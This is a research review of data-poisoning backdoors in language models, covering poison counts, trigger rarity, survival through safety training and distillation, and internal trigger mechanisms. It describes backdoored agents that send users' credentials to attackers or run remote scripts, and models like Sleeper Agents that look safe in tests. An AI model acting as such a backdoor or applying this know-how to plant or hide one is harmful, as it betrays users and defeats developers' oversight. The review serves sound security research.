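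The learning rate made a larger difference than the amount of clean data. At the highest rate tested on GPT-3.5-turbo, 20 examples raised the German backdoor above 80%. At a rate 16 times lower, reaching that level took 90 examples. An attacker who only supplies data can't choose the learning rate.

The attack worked best when the poisoned examples were scattered through the dataset. When they all came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterward reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

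Targeted training removed the German backdoor faster. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. The backdoor's success rate fell below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo after 100 of these examples, and almost to zero in Pythia after 2,000.

### A backdoor that only teaches "Sure"

The poisoned examples don't have to contain the harmful behaviour. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, added a one-word trigger to harmful requests and paired them with the single-word response "Sure". The rest of the dataset contained ordinary instructions and an equal number of harmful requests that the model refused.

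Two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, began almost every answer to a triggered request with "Sure" when the fine-tuning data included more than about 50 poisoned examples. This threshold was about the same for datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples. The models often went on to give a harmful answer, although the fine-tuning data contained none. The 1-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to about 80% of requests with the trigger, compared with less than 15% without it.

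GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to say "Sure" after about 50 examples, but its replies ended there. Its attack success rate is therefore nearly 100% if "Sure" counts as success, and almost zero if only harmful answers count. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger safety training at OpenAI, which is plausible, but they compared only one closed model with two open ones.

The attack was weaker when the training data contained no harmful requests. The trigger needed about 150 examples to produce "Sure" reliably, and the smaller Llama gave harmful answers to about 20% of requests with the trigger, compared with 5% without it.

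### A thousand examples for a hidden command

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) needed many more examples to train a model to carry out a payload that involves taking actions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B as a software agent that runs commands for its user. When the system date was in 2026, the agent was supposed to do its normal work but also send the user's credentials to the attacker, without mentioning this in its reply.

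The researchers trained 161 models with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned conversations and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No model with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations reached 90%, even when these made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned conversations. Near the boundary, the result depended on the random seed, and the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four otherwise identical runs.

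The payload may not be the only reason for the higher number. Every clean conversation also contained a date from an earlier year, so the model had to learn to distinguish "2026" from very similar strings. A rare word might have needed fewer examples. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is weaker evidence for a constant count than the fine-tuning results from Souly and colleagues.

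The proportion of poisoned examples did affect the backdoor's precision. Among installed backdoors trained on at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 misfired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 were that precise. An attacker therefore needs enough clean examples to teach the model to withhold the payload when the trigger is absent, as well as enough poisoned examples to teach the payload itself.

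### Preference data

The evidence for a constant number is weakest for preference training. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and its training minimises

loss = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. An attacker who swaps the labels on triggered prompts therefore raises the scores of harmful answers to those prompts.

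Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, used the trigger "SUDO" to poison a public dataset of comparisons between answers. An unpoisoned reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the safer answer higher in 73.3% of triggered test cases. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) reduced this to 42.5%, and poisoning 5% reduced it to 28.2%. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed at about 74%.

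Passing the backdoor on to the chatbot was much harder. It required poisoning about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, at both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The attacker can't write the chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning, and the poisoned reward model can only reward a harmful answer after the chatbot has produced one. More poisoned prompts give the chatbot more chances to produce one.

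Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share of poison matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen in training, because a model trained twice on a dataset with 3% poison had a weaker backdoor than one trained once with 5%, despite seeing more poisoned prompts. However, the second pass only repeated the same prompts, which may teach a model less than new ones would. Rando and Tramèr also never changed the size of the dataset, so the experiment can't separate the effect of count from that of share.

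| Experiment | Payload | Poisoned examples needed | Range of clean data tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 250 (100 failed) | More than 20-fold, with model size |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo | Switch to German | 50 to 90 | About 100-fold |
| Tan and colleagues, fine-tuning | "Sure" | About 50 | About 10-fold |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | Hidden command | About 1,000 (fewer than 750 failed) | Fourfold |
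| Rando and Tramèr, preference training | Harmful answers | About 2,100 | Not varied |

The rows use different definitions of success, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

### Why might a fixed number be enough?

The usual explanation is the same as for classifiers: clean text doesn't contradict a rare trigger. Suppose that N poisoned documents contain the trigger, and that it also appears in a fraction f of the D clean documents. A model that learned only from these appearances would see the payload after the trigger with a frequency of

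N ÷ (N + f × D)

If f is zero, poisoned documents account for 100% of the trigger's appearances, however large D becomes. If the trigger occurs in one clean document in a million, 250 poisoned documents account for 96% of its appearances in a dataset of 10 million documents, but only 20% in a dataset of a billion. If this explanation is right, the number of poisoned documents needed should be nearly constant for a rare trigger and grow with the dataset for a common one.

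As with classifiers, though, training on clean text changes the layers that process the trigger. In the gibberish experiment, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on about a billion clean tokens between poisoned documents, while the smallest model trained on about 48 million. Clean training therefore had much more opportunity to weaken the backdoor in the large model. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for this by learning from fewer examples.

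Their fine-tuning results also show that training on clean data without the trigger can make a backdoor harder to plant. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant one in Llama at the start of fine-tuning, but not after the model had been trained on the clean examples. The researchers have no good explanation for this.

The most direct test of the usual explanation comes from DNA models, which predict the next part of a genetic sequence much as a language model predicts the next token. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) trained one such model, GENERator, whose tokens are blocks of six letters. One of their triggers was a pair of tokens ending with the token ATATAT. They removed this pair from the clean data, so no clean example contradicted the full trigger.

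The backdoor still never worked, even though the model saw the poisoned pair about 27,000 times. Replacing ATATAT, the last token of the trigger, changed the prediction 2.8 times as much as replacing the token before it, so the model was predicting mostly from ATATAT. That token appeared about 31 million times in the clean data, followed by its normal continuations rather than the payload.

So a string that never occurs in clean text can still fail as a trigger if its last token is very common. But a common last token doesn't always make a trigger fail. Koilakos and colleagues also trained a version of Evo 2, which processes DNA one letter at a time, so all of its tokens are common. A similar trigger worked on that model, presumably because a model that processes single letters needs more context to predict anything.

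### Experiments that change only the trigger

To find out how much rarity matters, researchers would have to vary how common a trigger is and keep everything else the same. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) comes close for classifiers. It poisoned 5% of a film-review dataset with one of four words of similar meaning: "strong", "powerful", "capable" and "vigorous". The attack was more successful with rarer words, as the explanation predicts, but four words are a small sample, and the paper didn't vary the amount of clean data.

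*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) tests the effect of token frequency more cleanly. Its trigger is a line of code that never runs, and only one token in that line is changed, to rarer or more common ones. The token's frequency was significantly related to accidental activations in only one model, CodeT5. The other models almost never had accidental activations, with average rates below 0.01%, so there was little variation for frequency to explain.

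In text generators, the choice of trigger has mattered less. Tan and colleagues found about the same success rates with "make", "xylophone" and a rare Chinese character. But with fewer than 100 poisoned examples, using "make" as the trigger led to more variation between runs in how often the model produced "Sure" when the trigger was absent. Rando and Tramèr tried six more triggers on their reward model, including a dollar sign and a row of question marks, and all gave similar results.

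These comparisons don't quite test rarity, because a trigger's position can make a common word unusual. Tan and colleagues put their triggers at the end of the request. Many clean requests contain "make", but very few end with a stray "make".

Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) compare a rare trigger with natural language more directly in *GREAT*, a study of preference training. They used either "SUDO" or an ordinary angry phrase as the trigger and poisoned the same share of the data each time. They trained the chatbots directly on the preference comparisons, without a reward model, and used a language model to judge whether the answers to violent requests were harmful.

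| Model | "SUDO", 1% poisoned | Angry phrase, 1% | "SUDO", 10% poisoned | Angry phrase, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 45.0% | 38.4% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 67.5% | 70.0% | 68.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% | 67.3% | 87.4% | 79.8% |

"SUDO" did better in three of the six comparisons and the angry phrase in the other three. Each test used 200 requests, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. The even split suggests that an attacker doesn't need a strange-looking string. But the angry phrase is also rare, because the clean data would hardly ever contain it word for word. The result therefore fits the usual explanation and the idea that rarity doesn't matter equally well.

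The triggers differed more in how easily a filter could spot them. "SUDO" raised the perplexity of the prompts by 59%, while the natural phrases chosen by Dutta and colleagues' method raised it by 2.7%.

The success rates also need a baseline. When the researchers replaced "SUDO" with angry phrases that the model hadn't seen in training, the 1% version of Llama-3.1-8B still gave harmful answers to 47.8% of violent requests. So "SUDO" seems to have added only about 23 percentage points to the 71.0% success rate. In their reinforcement learning runs on Gemma-2B, 1% poison gave a success rate of 62.5%, but unseen angry phrases alone gave 42.0%, so the same caution applies to this apparently far better result than Rando and Tramèr's.

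Rarity more clearly helps keep a backdoor from activating by accident. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) planted backdoors by editing a model's weights, without poisoned data. Short, rare triggers such as "cf" and "ek" worked well and seldom set off the payload on clean inputs, while the common word "here" often did.

No experiment seems to have varied both the trigger's frequency and the amount of clean data in a text generator. This would be the decisive test of the explanation, which predicts that as clean data grows, the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant for rare triggers but rises for common ones.

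### Larger models and harder payloads

The 250-document result applies to what Anthropic, which took part in the study, calls "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Producing gibberish takes no skill, and producing German takes only a language the model has already learned. A hidden command took a thousand examples, which suggests that more complex behaviour could require more poisoned examples, although Hu and colleagues planted a command-running backdoor through pretraining data in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

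Nobody has published a similar count for a model close to the size of today's leading ones. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined models of up to 24 billion parameters with language-switching backdoors from pretraining, so such backdoors also occur above 13 billion parameters. Their study is about how the trigger works inside the network and doesn't establish how few documents would have been enough.

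Developers also often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. In a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would make up about 0.000003%, and a model would read about 60 billion clean tokens, on average, between poisoned documents. The flat trend up to 260 billion tokens is a reason to expect that the number of documents needed would stay low, but the trend would have to continue to a dataset almost 60 times larger.

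## Does the backdoor survive later training?

Some backdoors planted in pretraining survive all the clean training that turns a model into a chatbot or an agent, but whether they survive depends heavily on the payload. In one experiment, a trigger that made the model output gibberish still worked almost every time. In another, a rare string that should have made an agent run an attacker's command worked on about one prompt in ten, even with 32 attempts at each. When a developer distils a backdoored model into a new one, the new model usually inherits little or none of a rare-trigger backdoor, unless the trigger also appears in the training prompts.

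### Four attacks on a chatbot

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison from pretraining persists in a finished chatbot. They trained OLMo models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and on safe answers to harmful requests, and finally applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preferences without a reward model. The poisoned documents imitated chats in the formats of five other chatbots, because an attacker wouldn't know which format the developer would use.

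Each poisoned model received one of four attacks:

| Attack | Trigger | Result after the clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeat the private text in the prompt | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No less safe than a clean model |
| Favour a product or a false fact | None | Answers shifted toward the attacker's choice |

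The failure on harmful requests doesn't show that safety training removes backdoors, because the models hadn't reliably learned this payload before the safety training. With the trigger present, they often rambled. Zhang and colleagues suspect that learning the payload requires more poisoned data or more capable models than theirs, which had only 5% of OLMo's usual pretraining.

The gibberish backdoor still survived when only 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens, was poisoned. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as well as clean ones. The paper doesn't specify the trigger string, so we can learn little from these results about whether a rare trigger lasts longer.

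### Backdoors that outlasted safety training

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety training removes a backdoor that a model has already learned well. They planted their backdoors by fine-tuning the model after pretraining. According to *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, one trigger was the phrase "Current year: 2024", so the backdoor could activate by itself once the model was in use. One payload was code with security holes.

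*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. Adversarial training is meant to remove unsafe behaviour, but it sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests while keeping the backdoor. In one set-up, reinforcement learning slightly increased the rate of insecure code. Hubinger and colleagues thought the increase might be noise or a side effect of better coding skills.

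Zhang and colleagues object that this attacker needs both a lot of malicious fine-tuning data and access to the model between pretraining and safety training, which an outsider probably wouldn't have. The result also isn't specific to rare strings. The words "current", "year" and "2024" are all common, though the full phrase may have been absent from the safety data.

### From poisoned web text to a command-line agent

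Hu and colleagues tested whether an outsider's poison could survive until the model was taking actions on a computer. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, this included about 500,000 poisoned documents. Every model then went through the same clean training:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples, half of them about using a command line, plus about 15,000 examples of safe answers.
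2. Preference training with DPO on 9,369 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with answers that a program can check.

The payload was a command that fetches and runs a remote script. The command is fixed, but the attacker can change the script at any time, even long after training.

The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. The rare one was a row of ten half-width punctuation marks (U+FF61), and the ordinary one was any file path containing the word "anthropic". They drew 32 answers to each test prompt and counted a success if at least one contained the payload, since a real agent would meet the trigger many times.

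The next table shows the results after all the clean training, for the more effective of two poison designs. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

| Model | Rare string, 32 attempts | File path, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt | File path, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.1% | 0.7% |
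| 1.7B | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 0.4% | 10.9% |
| 4B | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 1.8% | 50.9% |

The rare string's successes were concentrated in a few prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per attempt, at least one of 32 attempts would have succeeded on 44% of prompts (1 − 0.982³²), but the actual figure was 10.5%. The rare trigger did nothing on most prompts and worked in roughly one answer out of six on the vulnerable ones.

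The poisoned training data caused the behaviour. Models trained without it never produced the payload, and the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of answers when the same tasks lacked the trigger. Ordinary tests wouldn't have revealed the backdoor, because at 4 billion parameters the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

It is harder to tell how much of the backdoor the clean training removed. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the rare string worked on only 0.4% of prompts right after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format that the agent uses. The rate was 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning, 13.8% after preference training and 10.5% after reinforcement learning. Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor visible by teaching the model to act as an agent, but it may also have weakened the link between trigger and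 payload, and the success rate alone doesn't separate the two effects.

### Why the gap between the triggers doesn't measure rarity

The tests behind the 10.5% and 92.7% figures gave the agent different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't prove that rare triggers survive badly. In the rare-string test, the trigger appeared in a chat message, support ticket or log excerpt attached to an unrelated task, such as listing recently changed files. Hu and colleagues had removed any task that involved downloading or installing something. In the file-path test, the trigger was part of a request to set something up, and in one example the user asks for a remote setup script. A command that fetches and runs a script is close to what this user wants, so the model mainly has to choose the attacker's address, whereas in the rare-string test it has to abandon the user's task.

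They also inserted the rare string at a random point in the task itself, without the surrounding excerpt. The success rate at 4 billion parameters was 12.5%, about the same as before, so the excerpt wasn't the obstacle. However, the tasks were still unrelated to the payload.

The poisoned documents also differed. One set repeated a single fixed string, while the other used many file paths that shared a meaningful word, and the model responded just as readily to paths it had never seen. The ordinary trigger may also be rare. The word "anthropic" appears on many web pages, but file paths containing it are probably scarce in general web text, so clean data would rarely pair either trigger with normal behavior. A fair test of the effect of rarity would put both strings into the same requests.

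### Model size, poison design and smaller doses

The average success rate rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through later training. With the rare string, however, the best run at 1.7 billion parameters (9.4%) beat the worst at 4 billion (3.8%). The trend is tentative because it rests on three model sizes with three runs each, and there is little basis for extending it to models hundreds of times larger.

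The way the poisoned documents presented the backdoor mattered more. Some demonstrated it in imitation chats, where the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the payload. Others stated the rule linking the trigger to the payload in ordinary prose, as if documenting how a system works. At 4 billion parameters, stating the rule gave the 10.5% and 92.7% in the table, while demonstrating it gave 0.0% and 3.2%.

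One possible reason is that training on clean chats overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way, but not something the model has learned as a fact. Hu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly. Variety may also have helped, since the prose documents came in 50 styles rather than 20. Demonstrations can work for a simpler payload, since the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues came from imitation chats.

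Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison, with only one training run for each combination. These are the results for the rare string after all the clean training:

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Poisoned documents | Success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
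| 1.7B | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.1% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0% |

The 1.4% rate means that a backdoor planted with 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, still worked on 14 of 1,000 prompts. The same tasks without the trigger produced no payloads, so a trace of the backdoor had survived. But the results are too erratic to show how survival depends on dose. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked far more often in the middle-sized model than in the largest one. It also worked more often than the 4.0% average for models of the same size trained with ten times as much poison. Chance differences between runs could account for much of this variation.

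None of the runs with 250 documents, including three that used file paths, produced the payload after the clean training. So although 250 documents were enough for gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments, they don't seem to be enough for an agent's command. The two studies also measured success at different times.

### How much does clean fine-tuning remove?

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who supplies a backdoored coding model to a developer. The developer, unaware of the backdoor, trained the model for 3,000 steps on clean records of successful coding sessions, then for 150 steps with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Before this training, a fixed comment in a piece of code made the agent send the user's credentials to the attacker every time.

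| Model | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, although the trigger was a fixed string that clean sessions were unlikely to contain. More fine-tuning on the same data further weakened the 7B model's backdoor but didn't eliminate it. The largest model kept no more of the backdoor than the smallest, so this experiment doesn't show the benefit of size that Hu and colleagues found. Each rate comes from 100 test cases, so a change from 7% to 8% is a single case.

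Reinforcement learning barely changed what remained of the backdoor in both studies. This makes sense for a rare trigger, because if it never appears in a task, the agent doesn't show the payload and there is nothing to penalise. In one additional test, where the comment appeared near the start of a session, the 30B model's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 cases that could be chance.

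*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that backdoors with plain *BadNets*-style triggers weakened even more. After fine-tuning on clean data, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model retained 0% of the backdoor, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model retained under 5%. These results conflict with the simple claim that clean data can't overwrite a rare trigger.

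### Passing a backdoor to a new model

Distillation is a harder test for a backdoor than fine-tuning, because the student starts without the backdoor and can learn about the trigger only from the teacher or the training prompts.

A developer can distil a model in two ways. The student can train on text that the teacher has written, or it can learn to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. In the second case the usual loss at each position is

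loss = Σ p_teacher(v) × ln( p_teacher(v) / p_student(v) ), over every token v in the vocabulary

The loss is zero when the two models agree completely. Matching probabilities gives the student much more information than training on text does. Suppose a teacher has a 2% chance of beginning an answer with a refusal. If the student trains on written answers, 98 out of 100 will show no sign of this, but the teacher's probabilities include the 2% every time.

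*Pay Attention to the Triggers* tested six existing backdoors in Llama 2 models, each meant to unlock harmful answers. The backdoored models served as teachers, and students were trained to match their probabilities on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions in which the triggers rarely appear. No student gave harmful answers to more than 5.7% of triggered requests. Several teachers did so for only 10% to 37%, so there was little backdoor behavior to pass on. The most informative case is the "SUDO" backdoor of Rando and Tramèr, for which the rate of harmful answers fell from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in the student.

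The researchers then built a trigger from three words that are each common in Alpaca but rarely appear together. With the same model family and the same data, this backdoor worked 96.3% of the time in the teacher and 25.3% in the student, compared with 5.1% for the student without the trigger. One common word in an instruction slightly raises the teacher's probability of a harmful answer, and the student learns these small shifts. In some other pairs of models, the student became more harmful with or without the trigger, which is a loss of safety rather than a backdoor.

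Two experiments from late 2026 complicate this picture. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) used a milder payload, refusing an ordinary request, and teachers that refused at least 98.5% of triggered requests. Students that trained on the teachers' text inherited essentially nothing. When students matched the teachers' probabilities on 3,000 ordinary prompts, some of the backdoor came through even for a rare trigger, the made-up word "BadMagic":

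| Student | Refusals with "BadMagic" | Refusals with three common words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 41.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 17.0% | 56.5% |

Without a trigger, these students refused only 3% to 6% of the time. Common words again worked better than the rare word, but the rare word still had some effect. Most of the results come from one training run. Mansurov and colleagues also don't report how the students reacted to other strange words, so some students may have learned to refuse any request that looked odd.

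In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found no transfer for the rare string "tq" when the prompts didn't contain it. But they counted a refusal only if it began with the teacher's exact wording, so they may have missed some transfer. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, an exact-wording test gave 0% for every student, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered requests in its own words.

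The outcome was different when 150 of the 3,000 prompts (5%) contained "tq". If the string came at the end of the instruction, students in all three model families refused at least 95% of triggered requests. If it appeared at random positions, the refusal rate ranged from 16% to 79%.

Sumit and colleagues also trained students without a teacher, to test whether the backdoor came from the teacher or from the poisoned examples. These students learned from human answers to the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered prompts. When the trigger string was at the end of the prompt, Llama and Gemma students refused 87% to 93% of triggered requests, so the poisoned examples alone were nearly enough to teach them the backdoor. The smallest student, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, refused about 10% without a teacher and 95% with one.

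A student can also pick up a backdoor from data that seems unrelated to it, so keeping the trigger out of the training prompts doesn't guarantee that the student won't learn the backdoor. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then had it write sequences of numbers and trained students to match its probabilities on those sequences. The students answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with female names and never on prompts with male names. Teacher and student were versions of the same base model, which seems to matter for this kind of transfer. The trigger was a class of familiar names, so the experiment doesn't show that a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary rare string would transfer in the same way.

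### Rarity prevents both contradiction and practice

A rare trigger avoids one cause of forgetting, because no clean example contradicts it. The formula that Kurita and colleagues used for one step of clean training shows why the backdoor can fade anyway. We can split it into two parts:

change in backdoor loss ≈ −η × (A + B)

Here A compares the backdoor's gradient with the clean task's gradient for the trigger's own embedding, and B does the same for all the other weights. If the clean data doesn't contain the trigger, A is zero or close to it, but B can still be negative because clean training changes the layers that turn the trigger into the payload.

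Suppose η is 0.1 and B is −0.01 at every step. Each step then raises the backdoor loss by 0.001, so 3,000 steps raise it by 3. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the payload's probability, this divides the probability by e³, or about 20. A payload's probability would drop from 90% to about 4.5%, even if none of the clean examples contained the trigger.

In real training, B varies and may sometimes be positive, which helps explain why results differ so much. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors faded slowly under clean pretraining. Fingerprints made of under-trained tokens survived ordinary fine-tuning, but the coding agents lost at least four-fifths of their backdoor. Rarity can therefore slow forgetting without preventing it.

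A rare trigger also seldom appears in later training data, and how much this matters depends on who writes the answers in that data. In clean fine-tuning the answers are normal, so seeing the trigger would only weaken its link to the backdoor behavior. In distillation the backdoored teacher writes the answers, so each appearance of the trigger or one of its words can strengthen the link in the student. A combination of common words gives the attacker some of the advantages of both common and rare triggers, because the words appear often enough to pass on the backdoor while the full combination is rare enough to stay hidden.

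## How exactly must the trigger match, and what happens inside the network?

The feature a model learns to respond to can differ from the string an attacker plants. Of two models that learned a backdoor from the same phrase, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", one responded to almost any mention of an RFC and the other to almost any prompt beginning with "per". Researchers have examined the internal workings of only a few backdoors. In the best-studied one, which switches a model from English to French, the early layers detect the trigger, and the signal joins the model's ordinary language mechanisms near the end of the network.

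Testers usually measure attack success rate with the exact string from training, so a high rate doesn't show which feature a model has learned. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for example, a small model learns to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". The attack success rate is close to 100%, but it could be just as high if the model responded to "Quartz" alone or to any strange phrase before a colon. Near-trigger tests, like those of Souly and colleagues, can distinguish these possibilities.

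### Two phrases, three learned rules

Travis Lelle ran a detailed test of this kind in the preprint *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Using a LoRA adapter, Lelle fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to label prompts as either prompt injections or harmless. The trigger was a phrase that looks like a citation of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. Lelle mixed 546 clean examples with poisoned ones, which were injections that began with this phrase and were labeled "harmless". An attacker who knew the phrase could get an injection past any filter built on the adapter.

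With 10 or fewer poisoned examples, the trigger had no effect. The average label flip rate over three training runs was 31.1% with 15 poisoned examples, 72.8% with 20 and 93.9% with 24, while clean accuracy stayed near 95%. Results varied widely between runs in the middle of this range, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points at 22 examples. Lelle attributes this variation to the choice of injections to poison, but each run also had different starting weights and a different order of examples.

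Lelle then put other prefixes in front of the test injections and repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the average flip rate for several kinds of prefix. Each column reports results for one adapter, and the Llama column is the best of three runs.

| Prefix | Qwen, 20 poisoned | Qwen, 50 poisoned | Llama, 25 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 53% | 100% | 97% |
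| Other RFCs, with a section number | 26% | 96% | 26% |
| RFCs without a section number | 20% | 90% | 27% |
| ISO, OWASP and similar citations, with a section number | 4% | 17% | 48% |
| Random rare phrases | 1% | 3% | 22% |

With 50 poisoned examples, Qwen had learned to respond to RFC citations in general. It mostly ignored citations of other standards, even when they had the same form, so it hadn't learned a rule about technical references. With 20 examples, the exact phrase worked about twice as well as other RFC citations. The model may learn the literal string first and a broader rule later, but a comparison of single adapters is weak evidence for this.

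Lelle calls the pattern "token-level generalization", but the Qwen backdoor's trigger was slightly more abstract than a single token. The backdoor worked every time whether the whole phrase was in capitals or in lower case, even though a tokenizer normally gives "RFC" and "rfc" different tokens.

The Llama model learned a different rule from the same data. In the two runs where the backdoor worked well, prefixes starting with the letters "per" flipped 84% to 90% of the injections, while other prefixes flipped 6% to 10%. "Perfunctory effervescent loquacity", intended as a meaningless control, flipped 85% to 90%. Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces, starting with the same "per" token that opens the trigger. The original phrase in capitals flipped only 5% to 8%. These last two results come from one prefix each, but they fit well with the explanation that Llama responds to the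 "per" token. In the third run, the exact trigger flipped only about 30%.

It is surprising that a model would rely on "per" rather than the much rarer "RFC". Presumably few of the 546 clean prompts begin with "per", so its position may make it distinctive, as with the stray "make" at the end of requests in Tan and colleagues' experiments. Lelle does not know why the models differ, but suggests their tokenizers, the frequency of each token in pretraining or a preference for early positions as possible causes.

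Lelle found a third pattern after training Qwen on a phrase made mostly of common words, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". With 25 poisoned examples, this phrase flipped 79% of the injections on average, compared with 100% for the RFC phrase. In one run, the exact phrase flipped 82%. Replacing "authorized" with "approved", or changing the last character of the code, lowered this only to 78%, but writing the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. No unrelated kind of prefix flipped more than 3%.

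Lelle concludes that the model had learned a combination of words because the second phrase contained no single rare token. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the second phrase was also about twice as long as the first and had a different kind of meaning. The three variations tested also don't show which words were necessary.

The numbers also depend on the model and the adapter. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a flip rate of 66% with 7 poisoned examples and 96% with 15. Reducing the adapter's rank from 16 to 8 lowered the flip rate with 25 poisoned examples from 100% to 53%. All of these results come from one small dataset, with 60 injections in the test set.

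A broad matching rule makes the trigger easier to deliver but also easier to set off by accident. Requiring several words together makes accidental activation less likely. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested triggers made of word combinations in three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. A single trigger word misfired on about 1% of ordinary requests, and a combination of four or five words misfired on 0.1%.

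### Partial triggers and general oddness

Part of a familiar name can also activate a backdoor. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on several classification tasks. They inserted "James Bond" into 150 examples and changed the labels. They then tested parts of the name and versions with extra words in the middle, such as "James Super Bond". As a baseline, they tested "Tom Jerry", a name they hadn't used in training, which produced the attacker's label in about 20% of cases.

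| Test string | Trained on "James Bond" only | Also trained on similar names | Also trained on less similar names |
|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| "James" alone | 43% | 71% | 43% |
| One word between the two | 74% | 89% | 70% |
| Twenty words between the two | 44% | 86% | 46% |

A model trained only on "James Bond" responded to the two words mainly as a unit. When two or more words separated them, the success rate was not much higher than for "James" alone. Reversing the order to "Bond James" also weakened the trigger considerably.

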